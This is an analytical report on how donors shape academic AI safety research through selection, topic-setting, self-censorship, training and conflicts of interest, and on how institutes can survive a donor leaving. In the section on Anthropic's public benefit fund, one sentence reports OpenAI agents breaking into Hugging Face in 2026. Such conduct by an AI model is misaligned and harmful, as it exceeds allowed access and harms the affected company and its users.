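| Choosing whom to fund | Donors pay people who already share their interests, and those people's groups grow | Recipients worked on the subject before the grant, and equally good applicants with other interests got less |
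| Setting topics | A funder announces what it will pay for, and researchers change their plans | Recipients move towards the topic after the call, compared with similar researchers who got nothing |
| Self-censorship | Researchers avoid work that might offend a donor | Withheld drafts, private warnings or anonymous survey answers |
| Training | Students learn the subject from a few like-minded people and later teach it themselves | Graduates of donor-funded programmes differ from similar students elsewhere, even years later |

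Donors can move a field towards their interests just by choosing whom to fund, even if no researcher changes anything. Every professor with a grant could then truthfully say that the money had no effect on their work.

### Choosing whom to fund

Some of the field's critics focus on its donors' beliefs. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres, the philosopher who criticised FHI, argue that a family of related ideologies motivates much of the effort to build AI with general abilities. They trace these ideologies, which include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They complain that people who want to make such AI safe rarely ask whether anyone should build it. They would prefer researchers to work on systems with defined tasks, which engineers know how to test.

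Gebru and Torres argue mainly about a movement's history and motives. They don't compare funded researchers with unfunded ones, so they can't show what donors with different beliefs would have paid for. Their complaint also fits some donors badly, such as Tallinn, whose priorities, according to Manifund, include speed limits for AI, veto committees and off-switches.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) reports that scholars have accused the AI safety field of excluding outsiders because of its ties to effective altruism and longtermism. If they are right, donors would seldom need to reject unorthodox applicants, because few such researchers would hear about the money or expect to get it. A list of grant recipients couldn't reveal this problem, so testing the criticism would require finding researchers who had considered applying and decided against it.

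It can be hard to tell whether a donor or a researcher chose what to study, as CHAI shows. Russell had proposed studying how machines could learn human values in an application to FLI a year before Open Philanthropy funded his centre, so the foundation didn't persuade him to take up the topic. But there were other approaches to AI safety in 2016, and the foundation's grant gave Russell's a centre with eight professors.

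Four winners of FLI's 2015 competition probably got their awards because of Amodei. This is the clearest case of one adviser changing who got money. Nothing in Open Philanthropy's account suggests that he chose them for any reason except the quality of their proposals, but another adviser with equally good judgement might have chosen four others.

Researchers influence donors too. In 2026 the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grant proposals. One of the four it has named is CHAI, a university centre that had already received almost $780,000 from the fund by 2022. The company says that the panel cannot approve or veto grants, and that its own earlier description of the panel was wrong.

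Much of the money was general support, which is good evidence that donors didn't control projects in detail. FHI could spend Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant on any of its work, and a professor at Cornell had similar freedom with Tallinn's money. But a donor who gives general support still makes an important decision about whom to trust, and a recipient who may want another grant in three years has reason to consider what would please the donor.

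### Setting the topics

Benchmarks are a good case for testing whether funders lead researchers to a subject. They accounted for 42% of the money in the sample of Open Philanthropy's university grants from 2024 and 2025. Open Philanthropy had already chosen the subject in November 2023, when it called for proposals to build benchmarks for AI agents. The professors who got the grants might have wanted to build benchmarks anyway, but they would probably have built fewer without the money.

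In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how medical researchers responded when the NIH offered money for particular topics. He found that it takes a great deal of money to move a scientist even slightly away from an existing line of work. If AI researchers are similar, a call for proposals mostly attracts people already close to the subject. But AI researchers may be more flexible, because a computer scientist can often start a new project without buying equipment or breeding mice.

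Coefficient Giving sets topics more firmly in *Project Tailwind*, its call for people to found AI safety organisations. It has published a list of initiatives it wants to fund and, according to Manifund, automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Even an excellent proposal on bias in hiring software would be rejected at that stage. Few professors will apply, because the call is for new organisations, but it may affect which problems their former students work on.

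Funders don't always follow their plans. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million through its "Freedom" panel but recommended $31.22 million, almost half the round's total. Its main panel accounted for only $13.49 million. An applicant who had chosen a subject to match the published budget would have misjudged where the money would go. Moskovitz's arrival as a second donor may explain some of the change, but the fund doesn't appear to have said so.

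Public and corporate funders also steer research, as FHI found when it took on work for the European Union and Amlin to pay its bills. Companies steer their own safety research too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorizes 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, based on their titles and abstracts.

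| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Working out what happens inside a model | 19 | 24% |
| Reliability on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Five smaller subjects | 11 | 14% |
| Risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling AI systems that may be disobedient | 0 | 0% |

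Delaney and colleagues think that commercial incentives help explain the pattern. Human feedback makes a chatbot more useful and less likely to embarrass the company, whereas a study of how several companies' systems might interact has less commercial value. The count leaves out unpublished work, and the companies' priorities may have changed since 2024. But subjects with little commercial value may progress slowly unless governments, universities or philanthropists pay for the research.

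Donors have since paid for some of the missing work. Macroscopic lists cooperation between AI systems as one of its priorities, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call, partly funded by Schmidt, was about the safety of many AI systems acting together. These donors are steering academics, but towards a subject that companies had neglected. If donors withdrew, companies and any remaining public funders would have more influence over research.

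### Studies that need people

Donors can also influence a field through what they don't fund. Experiments with human participants can show whether people rely too much on an AI system or whether it can manipulate them, but they are slow and expensive. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about the obstacles to such work, and interviewed 17 of them. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), respondents rated lack of time 2.6 on average, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and worries about their careers 0.9.

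One interviewee lost a major grant and couldn't carry out a planned study of how people interact with AI, which would have used methods from neuroscience and cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. On those figures, the planned study would have cost as much as 300 computational papers. The smaller figure probably leaves out salaries, though, and some computational work is far more expensive, such as Steinhardt's, at $863,000 a year for computing.

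The larger donors could afford more of these studies. The median university grant in the 2024–2025 sample was about $757,000, more than twice the cost of the neuroscience study. If few donors fund such work, they probably prefer other projects or receive few good proposals. One interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen some movement towards funding research on AI's effects on people.

Researchers' own preferences also affect what gets studied. Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate research methods for four possible harms, from people losing skills to human extinction. Sociotechnical researchers, who study technology together with its social setting, saw a larger advantage in studying people than technical researchers did. Supervisors discouraged some students from working with human participants. One doctoral student was trying to fit such work into a thesis that would still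 look like ordinary AI research to an adviser who cared mainly about benchmarks.

The survey supports the claim that money limits research with people, but not the stronger claim that AI safety donors caused the shortage. Bo and colleagues didn't report which funders had refused to pay, and respondents rated lack of time as a greater obstacle than lack of money. The team recruited mainly through one conference, and people who volunteered for an interview were probably more interested in human research than most. A better test would compare the applications that Coefficient, Schmidt and a public funder received. If studies with people made up 20% of the proposals but 5% of the grants, and reviewers had rated them as highly as the others, the funders' preferences would be the likely cause of the gap.

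### Researchers who censor themselves

The best-known account of pressure on critics involves a paper from the two oldest existential risk institutes. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*. They argued that what they called the techno-utopian approach to existential risk had too much influence on the field, and that it relied on the values of a small, unrepresentative group to decide which dangers mattered to everyone. They wanted the field to include a wider range of people and methods.

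On the EA Forum, Cremer described the reaction to their drafts. Some readers disagreed respectfully and improved the paper. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared that criticizing prominent people would cost the authors and their institutes money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. The authors said they had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, and that they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

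According to Cremer, the paper's opponents said that it lacked rigour, that the field was already diverse and welcomed criticism, and that the approach it attacked either didn't exist or wasn't dominant. These objections may be fair, but they don't address the claim that some people wanted to suppress the paper for the sake of funding. Cremer didn't name those people, which protected them but also made her account difficult to check.

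There is some evidence that donors didn't punish the institutes. FLI funded CSER's next director, who started in July 2023, about 18 months after the paper appeared. However, FLI wasn't the funder Cremer had named, and it would have been odd to punish a whole centre for one researcher's views. FHI's later record isn't useful evidence either way, because the Faculty of Philosophy was already restricting its hiring and fundraising.

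Researchers can censor themselves even if donors are completely tolerant, as long as they believe the donors aren't. Those who gave in to the pressure wouldn't have published a critical paper or an account of being discouraged, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common self-censorship is. The fear is more reasonable when there are few donors. Universities had an effective number of about 1.2 funders in 2025, so a professor who offended Coefficient would have had trouble finding as much private money elsewhere.

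Some recent funding decisions may have made researchers more careful about what they say in public. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation because of public statements, not the quality of the work. A postdoc who hears of this might say less, even if the fund would never object to their views. Funders could probably reduce this effect by publishing clear rules about which statements can lose someone a grant.

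### Training students in one outlook

Donors know that a grant lasts a few years, while a student who becomes a professor may teach for thirty. Open Philanthropy funded CHAI partly to bring people into AI safety, and FLI had the same aim for its fellowships.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how people in the field form and spread their beliefs. It covers four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper concludes that building the community and producing its knowledge support each other. For example, a student might discover AI safety on a forum, get career advice from people who met there, win a prize from one of the community's donors, and write papers that forum members discuss. People in the community later take their ideas to universities,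 companies and governments.

Ahmed and colleagues explain convincingly how one outlook could spread. But they didn't compare the students who joined with similar students who never did, so they can't tell whether the community changed people's views or attracted people who already agreed with it. The effect is also incomplete, since Cremer and Kemp both worked at institutes that the field's donors had supported and became critics of its dominant ideas.

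*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research, which studies problems such as bias, unfair decisions and a lack of accountability in systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then looked at who had written papers together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. The figure rose to 90.7% when they removed the 400 best-connected authors, so the links between the groups depend heavily on these authors.

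The separation is only partial, since about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both subjects. The groups also differ in training and methods, which could keep them apart even if donors had no influence. Roytburg and Miller measured joint authorship and had no data on funding. To test whether donors contributed, someone could add to their data the funders that authors thank in their papers, then check whether researchers worked with fewer people from the other group after their first AI safety grant.

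Some ethics researchers argue that concern about extinction diverts funding and attention from harms that people already suffer. Roytburg and Miller's sample includes 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, so ethics had not disappeared from the main conferences. But two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics, which probably raises the ethics total, and the number of papers doesn't show how much money each group had. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees complained that "the safety groups have money and presence" even at a conference meant for both.

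If donors have widened the gap, they may have done so mostly by funding separate fellowships, workshops and institutes for safety researchers. A doctoral student who has five years of funding and an annual workshop with others working on the same problems has less need to look for collaborators in another field.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

Several of the field's donors have owned part of a company whose models their grantees study. In May 2021 Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic. The company's announcement also named Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) as investors. These investors are behind four of today's funders (the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic), which together provided about 85% of the money in Manifund's figures for 2025. Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's next investment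 round in 2022, and FTX's creditors later benefited from the shares.

Moskovitz and Tuna's stake was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year. Tuna said this would let them put any significant profit into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They have no stake in OpenAI, although their foundation gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million in 2017.

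The Anthropic shares are probably worth much more now. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $1.5 trillion when it went public in the autumn. If the company was worth no more in November 2025 than in February 2026, and the vehicle has sold none of its shares, the stake would now be worth about $2 billion or more, before allowing for new shares that Anthropic has issued.

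Tallinn doesn't appear to have published the size of his stake in Anthropic. In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, an online discussion of the company's early backers, a commenter who is apparently Tallinn described a policy of investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds. The commenter admitted that this policy works badly if advanced AI arrives soon, because shares in a private company are hard to sell.

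A donor with a stake in Anthropic has a financial reason not to fund research that could reduce the company's value, such as work showing that its models are dangerous or supporting strict regulation. Tallinn, however, supports liability laws and limits on AI development, and FLI, which he helped found, asks its fellows to give up half their pay for a time if they leave for a company like Anthropic. He would be unlikely to pay for this if he were trying to protect his investment. Other investors may behave differently, and a bias could also affect smaller decisions, such as choosing between critical studies of two companies.

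Personal ties are harder to measure than shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant relationships, including relatives, close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update it at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers can recommend that the person tell the other decision-makers, that an independent reviewer examine the grant, or that the person take no part in it. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

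The public summary of the policy applies to Coefficient's team and doesn't mention what Moskovitz and Tuna own, so a programme officer with $1,000 of shares in an AI company could face more formal checks than the two donors. This omission is significant because the donors can rule out a whole subject, as they did in 2024.

### Foundations that own AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict, because much of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, runs the team that will choose the foundation's AI safety grants. If a university laboratory with one of these grants discovered that OpenAI's latest model could not be trusted with confidential information, publishing the result could lower the value of the foundation's shares and leave less money for future grants. The foundation could reduce the conflict by letting an outside panel choose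 recipients and promising not to review their results. It has not published its grants or their terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether it already does this.

Anthropic will soon be a source of large donations too. It plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. At the listing price, the fund would be worth about $75 billion and the founders' gifts $112 billion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The fund alone would be about 40 times what Manifund expects all AI safety funders to give in 2026.

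Most of this money may go to other causes, including global health and animal welfare, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. But if even 2% of the fund went to academic AI safety research, Anthropic would be helping to pay the academics best qualified to criticise it. That 2% would be $1.5 billion, about 14 times the estimate of what universities received from private donors for such research in 2025.

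The size of donations would also depend on the success of the industry under study. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next large wave of philanthropic money depends on AI companies' stock market listings. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which relied on a $36 million grant from Coefficient and investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. A serious accident could increase the need for independent research but also lower share prices, leaving donors less able to pay for it.

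Astralis avoids some of these problems by taking no money from major AI companies or their employees. A university could adopt the same rule for its safety research, but it might have to turn down more money each year as Anthropic's staff begin to donate.

### Coefficient's equity policy

Coefficient invests in some for-profit companies working on AI safety or biosecurity, because it thinks important work happens there. On 22 October 2026 it announced that, by default, it would now donate the shares it acquires this way to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, so that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures has a financial interest in the companies.

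Coefficient will donate the shares from its AI and biosecurity investments as soon as it receives them, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient expects to have put hundreds of millions of dollars into such investments by the end of 2027, although grants will remain its main way of giving. The shares may end up worth much more or nothing, and the malaria charity doesn't expect any cash from them for some time.

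Without the policy, Coefficient could profit from advice it had paid for. For example, it might invest $20 million in a company that tests AI models and also fund a university group that advises governments on regulation. If the group persuaded a government to make such tests compulsory, the company's shares would rise. Under the new policy, the malaria charity would get the profit.

Coefficient might still benefit a little, because it has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years. If money from the shares eventually paid for nets that Coefficient would otherwise have bought, Coefficient could spend its own money on something else. But this is a much weaker incentive than owning the shares.

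The policy has several gaps. It applies "going forward", so it doesn't cover the older Anthropic stake. A non-profit vehicle already holds that stake, so Moskovitz and Tuna can't profit from it personally, but their philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well. The words "by default" allow exceptions, and it would help if Coefficient promised to publish each one. The policy also doesn't cover the couple's personal wealth. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, which develops its own AI models, and he may still own shares in it.

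The four routes of influence don't depend on whether a funder owns shares. A funder with none can still pick the researchers it agrees with and set the topics of a call for proposals. Investments in companies may even create more competition for universities, since a professor with a good idea for testing AI models could have to compete with a company that has several million dollars from the same funder.

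### How could a study separate selection from steering?

The evidence is strongest that donors influence research by choosing whom to fund. Open Philanthropy's own account shows that one adviser changed who received money in 2015, and that the organization chose Russell because of who he was and what he already worked on. Funders also clearly set the topics of a good deal of university research. Cremer's account, which comes from one side of a dispute, makes it likely that some senior scholars feared losing money in 2021. It is plausible but not established that grants changed what most recipients studied, or that donor-funded training narrowed students' views. No published case shows a donor refusing a university grant to protect an investment in an AI company.

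Coefficient could settle part of this question with the records of its $40 million call for technical proposals in 2025. Researchers would need the reviewers' scores and a list of each applicant's papers from the three years before the decision and the three years after. They could then measure the share of each applicant's papers that covered the call's topics.

Selection is the difference that existed before anyone received money. If 40% of the winners' earlier papers were on the call's topics, compared with 25% for all applicants, selection accounts for 15 percentage points. To measure steering, the researchers would compare people who scored just above the cut-off with people who scored just below it:

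Steering = (winners' share after − before) − (losers' share after − before)

If the narrow winners went from 20% to 50% and the narrow losers from 20% to 30%, the grants raised the winners' figure by 30 − 10 = 20 points. We subtract the losers' increase because interest in AI safety is growing anyway, and some losers will have found money elsewhere.

The people who classify the papers should not know which applicants won grants. They should also judge the papers by their methods and questions, because a professor with a new safety grant has an obvious reason to use the word "safety" more often. Many of the grants will run into 2027, so a full set of later papers may not exist until about 2029. The estimate of donors' influence would still be too low if writing a proposal had changed the plans of applicants who lost.

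Comparing applicants misses people who never applied because they thought Coefficient would dislike their ideas. An anonymous survey could ask academics whether they had dropped a project or softened a paper for fear of losing funding, and which kind of funder they had in mind. It should include researchers who depend on governments and companies, since some self-censorship probably happens whoever the funder is.

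## What makes an institute less dependent on one donor?

Researchers have less reason to fear offending a donor if their institute could manage without that donor's money. Advisers usually tell non-profits to diversify, meaning to raise money from several sources so that they can survive losing one. The evidence for this advice is weaker than its popularity suggests.

Diversifying revenue helped non-profits' finances in some studies, made no difference in others and sometimes did harm. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager, who reviewed decades of this research for a 2019 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies), describe the findings as "messy and conflicting" in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*. Researchers also measure financial health differently, with some looking at income growth and others at how much income varies or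 whether the organisation survives. *Revenue composition and financial health*, which covers 11,335 emergency health and humanitarian non-profits from 2003 to 2020, found that diversification made their finances worse. The sample is large, but a disaster charity's income has little in common with a university institute's.

Hung and Hager give plausible reasons why having several sources of income could help or hurt a non-profit. If the sources are unrelated, the non-profit can survive the loss of one, and no single funder can tell it what to do. But each source takes time and its own kind of expertise, and income from a new source can reduce income from an existing one. In their example, a museum visitor buys a book that earns the museum $15, feels that this is enough support, and ignores an appeal that would have brought in $150. Similarly, private donors might think an institute no longer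 needs them after it announces a large government grant.

*How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Fine, 2007) seems to contradict the usual advice. Foster and Fine found 144 American non-profits that had opened since 1970 and reached $50 million in annual revenue by 2003. Of the 110 with good financial data, about 90% had one dominant type of funding, such as government contracts or individual donations, which provided just over 90% of their income on average. *Funding Strategies of Large US Nonprofits* (Kelley, Isom and colleagues, 2024) updated the research and again found that over 90% of very large non-profits relied mainly on one type.

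Diversification can still be useful, because Foster and Fine counted types of funding, not the number of funders. Population Services International, a health charity, once got over 90% of its roughly $4 million in revenue from the American government's aid agency. When its revenue had passed $200 million, most of it still came from government agencies, but these now included German, British and Dutch ones. An AI safety institute could likewise combine grants from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Leverhulme Trust. All three are philanthropic funders, so the institute could send them similar applications, but their money comes from separate fortunes.

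Foster and Fine studied only organisations that had succeeded, so they can't show how many others relied on one type of funding and failed. They also excluded colleges. Their earlier research suggests that size matters too. Youth charities kept diversifying until they reached about $3 million a year, and environmental groups until about $10 million. CHAI spent about $2 million in 2019. An institute of that size shouldn't stop looking for other funders just because much larger organisations rely on one type of funding.

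### Several funders at once

Adding a funder lowers an institute's concentration index but may not protect anyone's job. Suppose an institute spends $3 million a year, with $2.4 million (80%) coming from one donor and $600,000 from another. Its index is 0.68 and its effective number of funders is about 1.5. If the director raises another $1.8 million a year from a third funder and uses it to hire more people, the main donor's share falls to 50% and the effective number rises to about 2.5. But if the main donor leaves, the institute still has to find $2.4 million a year to keep everyone. It would be safer only if it used some of the new money to pay existing staff or build a reserve.

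It is hard to judge how diversified an institute's funding is from a list of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters of FAR.AI, the independent non-profit that a CHAI graduate co-founded, but doesn't give the amount from each. It claims that having a range of funders protects FAR.AI's independence and helps it offer long-term jobs. If all five gave the same amount, the effective number of funders would be 5. If Coefficient gave 80% and the others 5% each, it would be about 1.5. FAR.AI also planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, so much of the new money was probably for new salaries.

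Managing many funders also takes time. Each has its own deadlines, budget rules and reports, and a small grant can take nearly as much work as a large one. If each grant takes a director three weeks a year, eight grants take almost half the year. A single $2 million grant may therefore leave an institute more time for research than eight grants of $250,000, although relying on one grant is riskier.

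Some funders have increased the number of people who can approve a grant without adding many donors. About 40 people, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, can make the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fast grants, according to Manifund. This makes an applicant less dependent on one person's opinion, but the money still comes from the fund's own donors. Coefficient, by contrast, is expanding its service for advising other major philanthropists. Donors who use the service would bring new money to the field, but their advice would come from an organisation that already dominates the field.

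### Public and pooled programmes

For years, public funders mostly paid FHI and CSER for work on related subjects. Governments now also pay for research on the central problems of AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund research on making AI systems behave as intended. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government said the fund totalled £27 million and planned a second round. The Institute, which offers up to £1 million per grant, says it awarded more than £27 million in the first round alone. If that is right, the average grant was about £450,000, and the second round will need new money.

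The UK AI Security Institute's listed backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, AI companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft, and Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI's £5.6 million was 21% of the £27 million fund. The fund's effective number of backers would be 1.5 if one other backer had provided the rest, and it is probably higher because there are more than a dozen backers. The arrangement also puts a public body between companies and the academics who study their models.

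A pooled fund protects a researcher if one backer leaves, as long as the others stay. But the researcher still depends on a single fund, which can close. The AI Safety Fund, set up jointly by AI companies, pooled company and philanthropic money. It chose its second group of projects from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and the grantees included the University of Illinois and the University of Toronto. The fund now appears to be winding down, so those universities may not be able to apply again.

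The Alignment Project could still make universities much less dependent on one donor. Universities received an estimated $105 million in private AI safety money in 2025, about $94 million of it from Coefficient. Adding the project's £27 million, or roughly $36 million, would reduce Coefficient's share from 90% to 67% and raise the effective number of funders from 1.2 to about 1.9. Given these estimates, this is the largest effect the project could have had, because the calculation assumes that universities received all of its money and counts it all in a single year.

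In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026. The programme will pay universities to research interpretability, ways to keep AI systems within set limits, and ways to make those systems withstand deliberate attacks. These subjects overlap a good deal with AI safety. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), companies have neglected many of the problems that matter most to national security because solving them has no immediate commercial use. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Marge (2026) invited universities to take part. The people who shared the programme manager's letter on the forum LessWrong hoped the programme would bring alignment research into government and military use.

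DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) describes several awards each year for projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a first-round limit of $1.5 million, including overhead. The money can cover students, postdocs and part of a professor's salary, including the cost of release from teaching. Researchers request computing separately, so it doesn't reduce the amount available for salaries. For a laboratory that mainly needs people, $1.5 million is a lot for one year.

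However, AI Forge will be hard to rely on. Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's request for information, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. If the programme made five awards a year and each of those universities applied once, about one in 26 would win. Each university can submit only one proposal per round, so two AI safety groups on the same campus can't both apply as leaders. If a university submits several, the organisers consider only the first valid one. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead projects, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part. In late August the programme's website listed no active projects.

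A one-year award also covers only a fifth of a five-year doctorate. GovSignals expects a new call about every six months, but the programme will revise its list of problems just as often. A professor whose problem disappears from the list may have to change subject or find another funder while the student is still in second year. AI Forge would be most useful to an institute that already has long-term money and wants to hire an engineer or run a large experiment.

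Public money can also come partly from an institute's existing donor. NSF's earlier Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, provided $10.9 million for 11 projects at 15 universities and university research institutes. The programme was broader than one on existential risk. NSF lists work on power grids, self-driving cars and unfamiliar data, as well as a Harvard project on keeping generative AI to its intended behaviour.

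NSF's announcement gives only the programme's total funding, not the philanthropic partners' share. If they paid half, a laboratory that got half its income from the programme and half directly from Open Philanthropy would have two equal payers, and an effective number of 2. But Moskovitz and Tuna would provide 75% of its income, so the effective number counted by donor would be 1.6. If they paid only a tenth of the programme, the effective number counted by donor would be almost 2.

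Co-funding of this kind mainly diversifies who decides which projects get funded. A computer scientist who has no contacts at Open Philanthropy can apply to NSF, and the project then has the backing of a funder that other academics respect. Co-funding may also help a government agency learn to run a programme by itself. AI Forge lists NSF and a dozen other government sponsors, and no philanthropic ones, but nothing shows that the earlier partnership led to it. A laboratory worried about losing Moskovitz and Tuna's support should still count their share of any joint programme as money from them.

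Governments change their priorities too. NSF lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, and a senior NSF official expects the agency to be priced out of the most powerful computing. An institute that replaced one private donor with one government agency would be just as dependent on a single funder. Public money helps when it is added to private money, because an election that leads to cuts in NSF's budget is unlikely to make a donor like Tallinn withdraw at the same time.

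### Longer grants and exit grants

A long grant gives an institute more time to replace a donor who leaves. The Leverhulme Centre began with ten years of money, and CHAI had two consecutive five-year grants. But the money has to be firmly committed, unlike FLI's 2015 awards, which depended on yearly reviews. A donor who commits money for five years, however, can't easily move it to a better project in the third year.

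Even a five-year grant gives little protection near its end. A donor could avoid this by extending the grant by a year every year. If the donor promised $2.4 million a year for five years and kept extending the grant this way, the institute would always have at least four years of support left. The donor would pay the same $2.4 million a year as under an ordinary grant, but would have to keep about $10 million committed to one institute.

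A donor pays an exit grant only after deciding to leave. The grant may cover a final year in full or decline over several years. For example, a donor could pay $2.4 million over two years, with $1.6 million in the first and $0.8 million in the second, so that the institute could let contracts end gradually. Donors have to pay for work they no longer consider a priority, and some may hope that another donor will step in even without an exit grant.

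No AI safety donor appears to have announced an exit grant for a university institute. The nearest recent example is the Long-Term Future Fund, which set aside money for existing applicants when it closed in 2026, but it was not leaving an institute it had supported for years.

An institute also can't count on an exit grant when it needs one most, because a bankrupt donor can't pay and one who has quarrelled with the director may not want to. While relations with Open Philanthropy were good, Russell or Bostrom could have asked for a year's notice or a final payment instead. A written promise would still be less secure than money in the university's account. FTX's collapse, for example, left Kettnaker with a promised grant but no income.

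### Endowed posts

An endowment removes the need to renew a grant but takes far more capital. If all of FLI's $1 million funded CSER's director for five years, endowing that post at a 4% payout rate would have taken about $5 million.

Donors who expect very powerful AI soon have a good reason not to endow an institute. An endowment that pays out 4% a year takes 25 years to pay out as much as the donor gave, and pays out only 40% of that amount in the first ten. A donor who thinks the next decade will determine whether AI is safe would fund much more research in that time by spending the whole gift. Moskovitz and Tuna, who are already increasing their spending quickly, may reasonably prefer to fund five researchers now rather than one indefinitely.

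The terms of an endowment can also go out of date. A chair in "the control of superhuman game-playing systems" might have seemed sensible after a computer beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, but it would be an odd title for someone studying AI agents in 2026. A broad title makes it easier for the university to adapt, but also to appoint someone with little interest in safety. An endowed post frees a researcher from depending on the donor, but it makes the host university's choices more important.

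Even if Binghamton's donors endow posts with their $30 million, the university will still control appointments. An endowment wouldn't have saved FHI, because the Faculty of Philosophy could have left an endowed post empty.

### The same institute after its donor leaves

The institute that spends $3 million a year, $2.4 million of it from one donor, offers a way to compare these arrangements. In this example, the donor decides to leave halfway through the current grant, which it has already paid in full, and the other funder keeps giving $600,000 a year. The institute has no other reserves and makes no immediate cuts. The figures ignore inflation and the cost of ending contracts.

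| Arrangement | Donor's money left | $3 million budget lasts | Yearly budget after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year grant | $1.2 million | 6 months | $0.6 million |
| Five-year grant | $6 million | 2 years 6 months | $0.6 million |
| One-year grant and $2.4 million exit grant | $3.6 million | 1 year 6 months | $0.6 million |
| One-year grant and $20 million endowment | $1.2 million, plus the endowment | 6 months | $1.4 million |

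The runway is the donor's remaining money divided by the $2.4 million a year that the donor used to provide:

Runway = $3.6 million ÷ $2.4 million a year = 1.5 years

The endowment pays out $800,000 a year at 4%. Together with the other funder's $600,000, that gives the institute $1.4 million a year after the donor leaves. If each employee costs $150,000, the institute can employ 20 people before the donor leaves and nine afterwards. Without the endowment, it could keep only four.

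Six months is barely enough time to apply for one grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published its recommendations more than five months after its main 2026 deadline, and the university would still have had to process any grant. With one-year grants, the director would have to warn staff before knowing whether anyone would replace the money. Eighteen months would allow time for a second application if the first failed.

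The five-year grant does best in the table because the donor leaves halfway through it. If the donor left one month before the end, the institute could cover its full budget for only one more month. An exit grant would extend that to 13 months, whatever the length of the original grant. The exit grant is also by far the cheapest addition, at 12% of the cost of the endowment.

A $20 million endowment is large by the standards of academic AI safety, but it would still leave this institute unable to pay more than half its staff. Replacing the departing donor's whole contribution would take $60 million at a 4% payout. The donor could instead let the institute spend down the $20 million. That would cover the missing $2.4 million a year for over eight years, even with no investment returns, but would leave nothing afterward.

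A director who can't persuade anyone to pay for these arrangements can save some of the institute's income instead. Saving $200,000 a year for six years would build a reserve of $1.2 million, enough to extend the runway by another six months. But the institute would employ one or two fewer researchers each year, and some donors may ask why they should give to an institute with money in the bank. Nonprofit Quarterly warns of much the same reaction when a group looks well funded.

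### Salaries paid by the university

An ordinary university salary is often the most secure kind for a researcher. CHAI's founding professors have one, as do three of its graduates who are now professors elsewhere. The graduates' universities didn't have to create a permanent AI safety institute to employ them, and each professor can raise money from different donors.

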